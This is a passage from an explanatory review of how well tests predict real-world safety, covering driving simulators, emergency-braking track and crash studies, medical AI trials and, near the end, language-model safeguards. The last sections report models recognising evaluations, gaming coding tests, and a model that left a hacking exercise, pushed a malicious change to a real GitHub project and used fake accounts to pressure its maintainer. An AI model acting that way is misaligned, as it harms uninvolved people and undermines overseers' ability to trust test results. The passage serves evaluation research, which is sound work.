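Mixed reality and physical tests each produced four failures in eight runs. That result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the equal counts don't show that the rates are equal. The collisions also happened at the same place in both, which is stronger evidence that the tests agree. With simulated sensors, the car failed twice, but at a different obstacle, so those failures didn't predict any of the four physical ones.

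Mixed reality has its own errors. When Lambertenghi and colleagues placed two obstacles 160 centimetres from the car, the virtual versions overlapped the real ones with an intersection-over-union of only 0.29, the same measure testers use for detectors. They also acknowledge that the small car, simple tracks and unrealistic graphics may have made the gap between simulation and reality look larger than it would be for a commercial simulator. They expect similar problems with full-size cars but did not test any.

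### The right output for the wrong reason

A system may give the same output in simulation and in reality for different reasons. For example, a steering network could choose the same angle for a photograph and its simulated copy, but base it on the lane markings in the photograph and on an odd patch of sky in the copy. The agreement would then be a coincidence and might not hold in other scenes.

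Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, test for this by comparing maps of the evidence behind each output. For an image x, software searches for an altered image x* that shifts the model's output by a set amount while changing the picture as little as possible. It does this by minimising

(output for x* − target output)² + w × average pixel change + a penalty for speckled changes

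where w sets how strongly the search avoids altering the picture. The parts of the picture that had to change most are the parts on which the output depends most, so the evidence map is the size of the change at each pixel:

M(x) = |x* − x|

The team makes one map for the real image and one for its synthetic copy, averages each over a grid of 16 by 16 squares, and calculates the mean squared difference between the two grids. A small difference suggests that the model relied on similar parts of both images.

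To check that this works, the team retrained two copies of a steering model, one to steer by a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness encoded the answer, and the other to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new images, the team set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model. Nobody could have told the copies apart by their outputs, but their evidence maps differed. The map of the copy that used the patch was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and it differed from the original model's map about twice as much as the other copy's did.

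The main experiment used 96 real street photographs. Ten image generators each made a synthetic version of every photograph, and three perception models processed them all. One model chose a steering angle, another marked the drivable area, and the third marked lane lines. This gave 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of them (about 15%), the synthetic image looked similar to the photograph and produced a similar output, but the evidence maps differed a lot.

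That figure is less striking than it sounds, because the same rule would have picked out 13.5% of the comparisons even if similarity in appearance and output had nothing to do with similarity of evidence. The rule also ranks the images against each other. For lane lines, an agreement score of 0.20 counted as high because the average was only 0.12, so some of these outputs were hardly "right" in the ordinary sense. The stronger result is that agreement of outputs was a poor guide to agreement of evidence. The correlations between the output-agreement score and the difference between the maps ranged from −0.14 to +0.22 across the three models.

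The maps are uncertain. When the team made them by a second method, the results correlated well with the originals for the drivable area (0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The check with the planted patch worked only for the steering model. Generators trained to produce matching evidence did not perform significantly better than the ordinary generator.

Safaei and colleagues limit their claims to these photographs, generators and models. They suggest treating a mismatch as a reason to inspect or reject a piece of simulated evidence, but not treating a match as proof of safety, which seems right. The comparison takes about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, so it is a quick way to choose which simulated scenes to inspect more closely.

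### Deciding whether a simulator is good enough

A credibility assessment is a judgement about whether a simulator is accurate enough for a particular use. It has to begin with the use because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues argue in their survey, different decisions need different evidence. A fairly crude simulator is enough for finding failures, because testers can confirm each failure on a track and a false alarm wastes only a few runs. A developer who wants to claim that a car passes a test has to show that the simulator doesn't miss failures. To estimate the risk on public roads, the developer must also know how often each situation occurs there.

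The developer should then compare the simulator with physical tests that were not used to tune it, including cases close to the line between pass and fail, where small errors change the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality, as the results from the Californian track allow. A simulator could miss most of the rare failures and still have a high percentage for overall agreement. Agreement between two simulators cannot replace physical tests, since both may make the same mistake.

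The developer also has to state how uncertain the simulated results are. Repeating a simulation reduces the effect of random variation but doesn't correct errors in the model. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of the stopping distance, but it will be too short.

A limited number of physical tests can correct such an error. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention a method called Sim2Val, which uses a standard statistical technique known as control variates. Testers run some cases both physically and in simulation, run many more in simulation only, and calculate

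estimate = r + b × (S − s)

Here r is the average physical result, s is the average simulated result for the same cases, S is the average over the large simulated set, and b adjusts for differences in scale. Suppose that in 20 paired tests, the real car stops on average 2 metres short of a dummy and the simulated car stops 3 metres short. Over 10,000 simulated tests, the average is 3.4 metres. With b set to 1, the estimate for the real car is 2 + (3.4 − 3), or 2.4 metres. Subtracting s removes the simulator's one-metre overestimate of the gap.

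The number of physical tests this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the paired results. With the best choice of b and a very large simulated set, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, the 20 paired tests give about as precise an estimate as 105 physical tests alone, but at 0.5 they match only about 27. The paired cases also have to be a fair sample of the larger set. The method works well for averages such as stopping distance but is much less useful for rare failures, because 20 paired tests will probably contain none.

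If the simulation's remaining error could turn a pass into a fail, the result of the simulated test is "unresolved". The developer can then run that case physically, which is a better use of track time than repeating cases that the car passes by a wide margin.

UN guidelines on assessing automated driving recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any conclusions about situations they did not compare. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles also requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their virtual test tools are credible. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, combines checks on the simulation model with physical tests. Its virtual-testing procedure allows the simulated car to have idealised perception, so a good result is evidence of how the car responds to a hazard but not of whether its sensors would detect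 one. Lambertenghi and colleagues think researchers still need to turn the general aims of official guidance into measurable limits for specific claims.

### Whether perception always needs physical tests

The experts Song and colleagues interviewed also judged simulators by their purpose. They thought a simulator that is adequate for testing planning or control might not suit perception tests, because they found perception particularly hard to simulate. Lighting, shadows and the behaviour of real sensors are difficult to reproduce. Newer techniques can rebuild realistic scenes from photographs, but they still have trouble with reflections and materials. The experts considered physical tests necessary whenever hardware, delays or sensor effects are central to the claim.

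One of the experts interviewed also raised the effects of compressing a network to run on the car's computer. Even a perfect simulator would miss these effects if it ran the original network. The interviews are useful evidence of how companies think, but not of how well their methods work. The researchers found seven of the nine experts through their own contacts and did not inspect any test records.

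A stricter rule would require physical tests for every claim about perception. The best argument for it is the small-car experiment, in which correcting the car's motion didn't correct the results, and the simulated sensor data both masked real failures and produced false ones. Realistic graphics wouldn't necessarily be enough, since Safaei and colleagues found that a model can give similar outputs for similar images while relying on different evidence.

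Simulated images can still answer some questions about perception. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev and colleagues tested five object detectors on stop signs, mostly in the CARLA driving simulator. Fog and a low sun harmed detection most, and detectors did even worse when bad weather coincided with a partly hidden sign. The team used recordings from a real test vehicle only as a qualitative check. These results are reasonable evidence about which conditions to worry about, but neither they nor tests on artificially damaged photographs would justify a claim that a detector finds 95% of signs in fog.

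The strict rule is therefore right about claims of absolute performance, except that it should require data from real sensors, which recordings can supply, rather than physical tests. A developer could measure a detector's misses on recordings from the target camera, including how long each run of misses lasts, and then feed misses with the same pattern into a simulation of planning and braking. The recordings would support the claim about perception, and the simulation would support the claim about what the car does next. The developer would still need a few track tests to check that the two fit together, since recordings don't change in response to the car's actions.

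A physical test can also differ from real road conditions. The dummy in California was designed to look like a person to the car's sensors, but it moved in a straight line on a motorised platform, at a site with clear lane markings and fresh paving. Recordings of real people in real fog would be better evidence for a claim about pedestrians in fog than any number of runs against that dummy on a clear day.

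## Fixed tests compared with field records: emergency braking and hospital software

Emergency braking has both published track results and years of crash records, so it is a good case for checking how well tests with dummies predict what happens to people. Much of the American evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. IIHS began rating pedestrian braking in 2019 with a daylight track test. A car drives towards an adult dummy crossing the road, an adult dummy walking along its edge, or a child dummy darting out from behind two parked cars. Cars that slow more before reaching the dummy get a better rating, up to a maximum of "superior".

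### Pedestrian crashes by day and by night

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then looked for the same benefit on real roads, using nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving 2017–2020 models. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), cars with pedestrian braking had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes than the same models without it, and a 30% lower rate of crashes that injured someone. For about 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also had data on the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning.

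| Situation | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, no street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

Only some of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, so the study could have missed a modest benefit there. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Cicchino more carefully reports a lack of evidence that the system works in the dark. The result still matters because three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night, so a system can prevent a quarter of all pedestrian crashes but a much smaller share of deaths.

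Track tests soon supported the less hopeful interpretation. IIHS repeated its daylight test in full darkness with eight small SUVs. Seven used cameras, and their performance generally fell from "superior" to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The eighth used only radar, which doesn't need light. It did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight.

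IIHS introduced an official night test in August 2022. An adult dummy crosses the road or walks along its edge, in less light than a full moon gives, and the car makes five runs at each speed with each headlight setting. In IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), 11 of the first 23 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, compared with 19 of the same 23 in daylight. In the night test, only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy at every speed with both high and low beams.

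### What the dummy wears

IIHS's standard dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025), researchers dressed an adult dummy in four other outfits: all black, all white, a reflective jacket over black trousers, and black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. They drove three 2023 car models at it in the dark at 25 mph. The Honda CR-V, rated "advanced" at night, hit the dummy in 84% of its runs. The Mazda CX-5, which had no night rating, hit it in 88%. The Subaru Forester, rated "superior", hit it once.

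The 84% doesn't quite contradict the CR-V's rating, because the rating takes account of results with high beams, while the clothing experiment used low beams in all but one of its combinations of outfit and lighting. On an unlit track, the CR-V failed to slow even for the dummy in black with low beams, but slowed by 40% with high beams. Comparing outfits under the same lights isolates the effect of clothing better, so the table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams and 20 lux of road lighting, the level that US federal guidance recommends for crossings.

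| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda didn't slow for the strips under any lighting. David Kidd, who led the study, suspects that the moving strips confused the sensors, but nobody has established the cause. White clothing improved the Honda's performance and worsened the Mazda's, so results for one car are a poor guide to what another will miss. The researchers didn't use real safety clothing, which is usually bright orange or yellow, and IIHS wants further tests with it.

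The experiment shows that a robustness requirement in a safety argument also has to specify what pedestrians are wearing. A road worker would have been at risk even with weather, light and speed all within the range of the standard night test.

IIHS has made its ratings harder to earn. Since 2023, its highest award has required a strong result at night, and its pedestrian ratings now emphasise performance in the dark. To win the award under the 2026 rules, a car's standard equipment must earn the best pedestrian rating, now called "good", and 45 models had won by March (IIHS, 2026). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has also added pedestrian braking to its ratings, but it delayed the start by a year, to 2027 models (NHTSA, 2025). The Tesla Model Y passed the new tests early, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass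 new US driver-assistance tests* (2026).

### Rear-end braking: a narrow test and a good field record

By contrast, automatic braking for other vehicles prevented many crashes unlike those in its fixed test. IIHS's original test, introduced in 2013, drove a car towards a stationary one at 12 and 25 mph. IIHS (2022) reports that Kidd compared this test with national crash records and found that it matched only about 3% of police-reported rear-end crashes and 1% of fatal ones. Yet automatic braking was already cutting police-reported rear-end crashes by about half, far more than it could have by preventing only the crashes that matched the test.

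The 3% is probably too low. The records don't include crash speeds, so Kidd used the speed limit instead, and a car in a queue on a 45 mph road may be travelling at only 10 mph. Data recorders from a sample of crashed cars showed that they had been travelling 2 mph below the limit on average, but the sample included only crashes bad enough that a vehicle was towed away. Even so, IIHS concluded that the systems were preventing crashes above 25 mph. It had some reason to expect this, because when it designed the test, the cars that did best at 12 and 25 mph had also done best at higher speeds.

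The test then stopped being useful, because about 85% of the 2022 models that IIHS had evaluated earned the top rating. IIHS replaced it with a harder test, run at 31, 37 and 43 mph, that adds a motorcycle target and a lorry trailer. Only three of the first ten small SUVs earned one of the two best ratings. Less than a year later, 22 of the next 30 vehicles did, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). Some of the rise may be due to the different kinds of vehicle in the two groups. But tests by AAA, an American motoring organisation, also found improvement. In AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, compared with 51% for 2017–2018 models.

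Heavier vehicles perform worse in crash avoidance tests. Claims Journal's *Cargo Vans, Work Pickups Struggled in IIHS Crash Avoidance Tests* (2026) reports that marginal and poor ratings were common among cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups in October 2026, so a van with automatic emergency braking may not brake as well as a car with the same feature.

### How a crash study isolates the effect

The largest crash studies come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. Its 2025 study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states.

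The analysts don't know how far each car was driven or in what traffic, so they use a method called quasi-induced exposure rather than comparing crash totals. For each group of cars, they count the crashes in which the car ran into the one in front, which automatic braking should prevent. They also count the crashes in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car, which the braking shouldn't affect. They use this second count as a control, to stand in for the amount of traffic the cars met.

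effectiveness = 1 − (front crashes ÷ control crashes, with the system) / (front crashes ÷ control crashes, without it)

| Cars | Hit the vehicle in front | Struck from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

These raw counts give a reduction of 58%. But cars with automatic braking are newer and may have different drivers, so the analysts adjust for model year, vehicle type, the driver's age and sex, weather, lighting, speed limit and several other factors. This lowers the estimate to 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

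The adjustment changes the estimate far more for pedestrian braking. The same formula applied to PARTS's raw counts for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles gives a 26% reduction. After adjustment, the reduction is only 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit therefore came from other differences between the two groups.

This is much lower than IIHS's 27%, for several possible reasons. Cicchino compared cars of the same model whose buyers had or hadn't chosen the system as an option, while PARTS compared across 168 models. PARTS also counted cyclists and scooter riders, whom some systems weren't designed to detect. And it had about 17,000 relevant crashes, more than ten times as many as Cicchino, so chance is less likely to have distorted its result. Two statistical methods supported Cicchino's estimate, one of which used crashes per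 insured vehicle instead of a control count, but a cautious developer would still claim the 9%.

Neither study could correct for every source of bias. PARTS had data on whether the factory had fitted a system but not on whether the driver had switched it off, so its figures describe cars sold with the feature, whether or not it was on. People who choose safety options may also drive more carefully in ways that age and sex don't capture. If automatic braking sometimes stops a car for no reason and the driver behind hits it, the crash adds to the control count and makes the system look more effective than it is. The narrow interval of 48% to 50% reflects only the uncertainty from chance, not these possible biases.

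A second study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), divided the same crashes by severity. The reduction in rear-end crashes was 49.1% overall, 55.3% for those with at least moderate injuries, and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries. The smaller benefit for the worst crashes fits PARTS's earlier finding that automatic braking was less effective when the vehicle in front was a motorcycle, bus or large truck. Kidd found that motorcycles and trucks were the struck vehicle in more than 40% of fatal rear-end crashes but rarely in nonfatal ones.

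The PARTS data also allow a direct check on whether a fixed test predicts results on the road. In NHTSA's tests of rear-end braking, for example, a car might approach a slower vehicle at 45 mph. Models that didn't meet the test criteria prevented fewer real crashes than average, so the tests have some predictive value. But models with no recorded result did better than average, so the tests are far from a complete guide.

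Crash records don't yet confirm the better track results for pedestrian braking. PARTS found no statistically significant difference between 2015–2019 and 2020–2023 models, but its crash data end in 2023, too early to include most cars designed with the night test in mind.

Later studies will be harder because there will soon be hardly any new cars without automatic braking to compare against. IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2026) that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. For models from 2020 onwards, PARTS already has to assume that cars in general kept improving at their earlier pace.

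### Intersections and the American braking rule

Intersection tests show that performance on a test can improve quickly but narrowly. Clarksville Online's *Automatic Emergency Braking Absent When You Need It Most* (2022) describes AAA's 2022 tests, in which four cars met a vehicle crossing their path or turned left in front of an oncoming one. Every run ended in a crash, with no warning or braking.

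AAA tested four 2026 models with intersection braking in November 2026. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) reports that all four avoided every collision in a standardised left-turn test, but only the Tesla Model Y avoided a collision when another vehicle turned into its path. The Hyundai Tucson also failed to respond in left-turn runs made without a turn signal. Perhaps its software uses the signal to predict a turn, which would be a reasonable way to avoid unnecessary braking. But drivers often forget to signal, and those who forget may well be the ones who haven't noticed the oncoming car.

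American law is due to require much more than these tests do. In 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that requires new light vehicles to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the systems must also brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, and an industry group has challenged the rule in court.

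On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency explains that 2025 models had trouble in preliminary tests at high speed and in low light. The title is premature, because the public has 60 days to comment and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The agency has also asked for data on false braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

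Both sides have evidence. The track results support NHTSA's view that many current cars would fail, but the rise in IIHS's ratings suggests that carmakers improve their cars fastest when a harder test is about to take effect.

### A sepsis alarm in someone else's hospital

Hospital software raises similar problems, but its missed cases are easier to find in the records. A hospital usually learns eventually whether a patient had the disease, while a driving log rarely includes a pedestrian whom the car failed to detect but did not hit.

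Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

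Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. With an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Among the patients it correctly flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and alerts are most useful for these patients.

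Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before switching the model on. This is a fair objection to the 67%, because a lower threshold would have caught more patients, though with more false alarms. But it doesn't apply to the area under the curve of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold, so choosing a better one can't improve it.

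A more likely explanation is what the model was trained to predict. Epic's definition of sepsis onset depended partly on when clinicians started treatment, and the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A model can score well on such data by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the illness, the model did no better than chance. Their patients also came from Michigan, so the study supports this explanation but doesn't show how the model performs elsewhere.

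In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the right faults, but they also mean there is no longer a single model to validate, since each hospital's version has different weights. A good result in one hospital is evidence about the training method, but the next hospital still needs to test its own version on its own patients.

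### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a model that detects this damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on images from Thailand's national screening programme. The model detected 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, while the programme's human graders detected 74%. The test used patients from the right country but included only images good enough to grade.

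Beede and colleagues then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to assess. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients a day. The nurses sometimes saw nothing wrong in images that the system had rejected for being partly blurred or dark.

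The protocol sent anyone without a usable image to a specialist, often in a hospital far away, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the possible journey. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. These problems don't contradict the 97% detection rate, which applies only to readable images. If a clinic can't get a readable image from one patient in five, what happens to those patients depends on the clinic's procedures rather than the model's accuracy.

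The tool did better in a later study of nine Thai primary-care sites. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who reviewed the images. The problems in the first clinics were therefore not permanent limits of the technology.

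### Mammography in Sweden

The best field evidence for a medical AI tool comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, the results didn't need the adjustments that changed PARTS's estimates so much.

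Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) give the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and false alarms did not increase. Interim results had already shown 44% fewer readings with AI.

To calculate these detection rates, the researchers needed to know how many cancers screening had missed, so they counted the women who were diagnosed before their next screening. These "interval cancers" were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduces them, but halving much of the reading work didn't lead to clearly more missed cancers.

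The trial tested the AI together with the radiologists and the rule for sharing out the work, so its result supports a claim about that combination, which is what a clinic would use. The radiologists were mostly experienced and used a single AI product, so a clinic with newer staff or different software would have to justify relying on the trial's result.

### Why the results part ways

These cases suggest five reasons why fixed tests and field records differ. Some can also arise in simulators, but here they affected physical tests and real patient data.

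| Cause | Example | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Untested conditions | Pedestrian braking on unlit roads | A separate result for each condition in the operating domain |
| Unrepresentative test objects | Dummies without reflective strips | Tests that vary the object as well as the scene |
| Selected data | Retinal images already judged readable | A count of every case, including those the system rejects |
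| Changes in people's behaviour | Nurses steering patients away from screening | A trial with the people who will use the system |
| Products tuned to the test | Possibly the left turn that worked only with a signal | Variations that the developer hasn't seen |

Many braking systems are still untested in bad weather. Interia's *Ważny system zawodzi przy złej pogodzie*, a Polish report, describes how the German motoring club ADAC drove six cars at 30 km/h through artificial rain and fog towards a pedestrian dummy and a stationary car. Scores ranged from 92% for a Mercedes CLA to 38% for a BYD Seal, and most of the cars reacted to neither obstacle in dense fog. Euro NCAP planned to include bad weather in its ratings from 2026, but it planned to use the manufacturers' own data.

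ADAC particularly praised a Subaru that warned the driver about poor visibility and switched its emergency braking system off in a controlled way. The BYD barely reacted in heavy rain and dense fog and gave no warning. Either car's developer could exclude dense fog from its operating domain, but only the Subaru's driver would be warned when the exclusion applied.

People's behaviour can also cancel out the benefit of a component that works as designed. In the first PARTS study, systems that only warn drivers when they leave their lane had no statistically significant effect on crashes in which a car ran off the road. Systems that also steer reduced those crashes by about 5%. PARTS suggests that some drivers switch these features off. A track test of whether the warning sounds at the right moment doesn't measure whether drivers will leave it on or react to it.

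Tuning to the test is the hardest of the five to establish, because a car can pass whether it was improved in general or only for that manoeuvre. Tuning isn't inevitable, since carmakers had strong reasons to do well in rear-end braking tests at 12 and 25 mph, and their systems still prevented crashes at higher speeds. An assessor can check for tuning by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the dummy's clothes or the turn signal, and repeating the test. If the car's performance drops sharply, its original score is weak evidence of how it performs outside that test.

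## Language-model safeguards and models that recognise a test

Changing a detail of a test, such as the test dummy's clothes, can reveal that a car was tuned to that test. This kind of check is harder to do on a language model, because the model reads the test and can sometimes recognise that it is being tested.

The safety-relevant component here is usually either a classifier or the model's own trained refusals. A classifier is a separate program that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks the ones it scores as dangerous. Developers train refusals into the model itself by rewarding it for turning down harmful requests. The same training is also supposed to restrain a model working as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools such as a web browser. A developer can switch a classifier off without changing the model, so a test result means little unless the tester says whether the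 classifier was on.

### What developers claim and what they measure

A developer might claim that a person without specialist training can't get substantial help from the model in making a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that directly, so developers offer proxies, such as the block rate (the share of harmful test requests that the safeguard blocks) and the false-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that it blocks).

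The two rates have to be read together because, as with the stop-sign detector, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when real cases are rare. As a hypothetical example, if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that blocks 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones will block about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. Most complaints will be justified, and the developer will be tempted to loosen the classifier.

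The block rate is also measured per request, while the claim is about people. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal. Developers therefore also report results for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which it publishes the model's safety tests, has separate sections for fixed jailbreak prompts, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Good results for one version may not hold for the next. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its November models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks in some respects, and that it adjusted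 what they refuse.

Tester hours measure how long skilled people tried to break a safeguard. They are evidence of robustness only if the same people would have broken a weaker safeguard in that time. Human hours may also become a poor measure of the resources an attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says in a published summary that in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

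Bug bounties pay outsiders who report a successful attack, and they attract people the developer would never have thought to hire. If nobody claims a bounty, perhaps nobody could break the safeguard, or perhaps the reward was too small, or someone broke it and kept the method secret. An assessor can learn very little from the lack of a payout unless the developer also publishes how many people tried and for how long.

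### The evaluation gap

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), prepared with help from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. It says reliable testing became harder during 2025 because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

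Loopholes alone can make a test result meaningless. The non-profit evaluator METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks to estimate the length of task it could complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs that broke the rules as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

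Results also change with details that testers often leave out. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions about safety and social bias to one OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that most testers use, with and without web search, three times each. Without search, the website was slightly less accurate on both sets of questions. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points and, on one set, made the website the more accurate of the two. The model gave different answers to up to 21% of the questions when they were repeated under the same conditions, and it often answered a question in one setting that it had refused in another.

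The website adds its own instructions and moderation to the model, which may explain some of these differences. The questions had fixed answer options and nobody was attacking the model, so the results can't be used to estimate the size of the effects for a weapons classifier. But most people use the website, and a developer who measures refusal rates only through the programming interface is testing a different product from the one they use.

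### Two kinds of recognition

A language model can behave differently in a test without anyone intending it to. It was trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, so it can recognise a scenario with an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave as a test. A braking system doesn't behave better because the pedestrian is a dummy, and Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in emissions tests only because engineers had written software to detect the tests.

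*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can recognise a test. If the model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test overestimates the danger. If it concludes that somebody is testing its conduct, it may behave unusually well, so the test underestimates the danger.

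Testers mostly measure recognition by reading the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it acts, and counting the runs in which it mentions a test. This misses runs in which the model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Testers can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for, although the question may suggest the answer. The two methods can give very different figures. AISI ran simulated hacking exercises on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In 2% of runs, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the exercise might be a test of its conduct. When asked afterwards, it identified that purpose 45% of the time.

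Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 24% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra's did so in 89%. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of evaluation awareness, and Mowshowitz expects future versions to be evaluation-aware all the time unless OpenAI changes its approach.

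Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation-awareness rate of 0.76%, or about one task in 130, in its own internal traffic, where the work was real. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is in one.

Hiding the signs of a test is hard. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an AI agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and trying to remove the clues. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

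### What Mythos 5 did in July

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time.

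After its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 went outside the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to a small software project on the public site GitHub and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The attack failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

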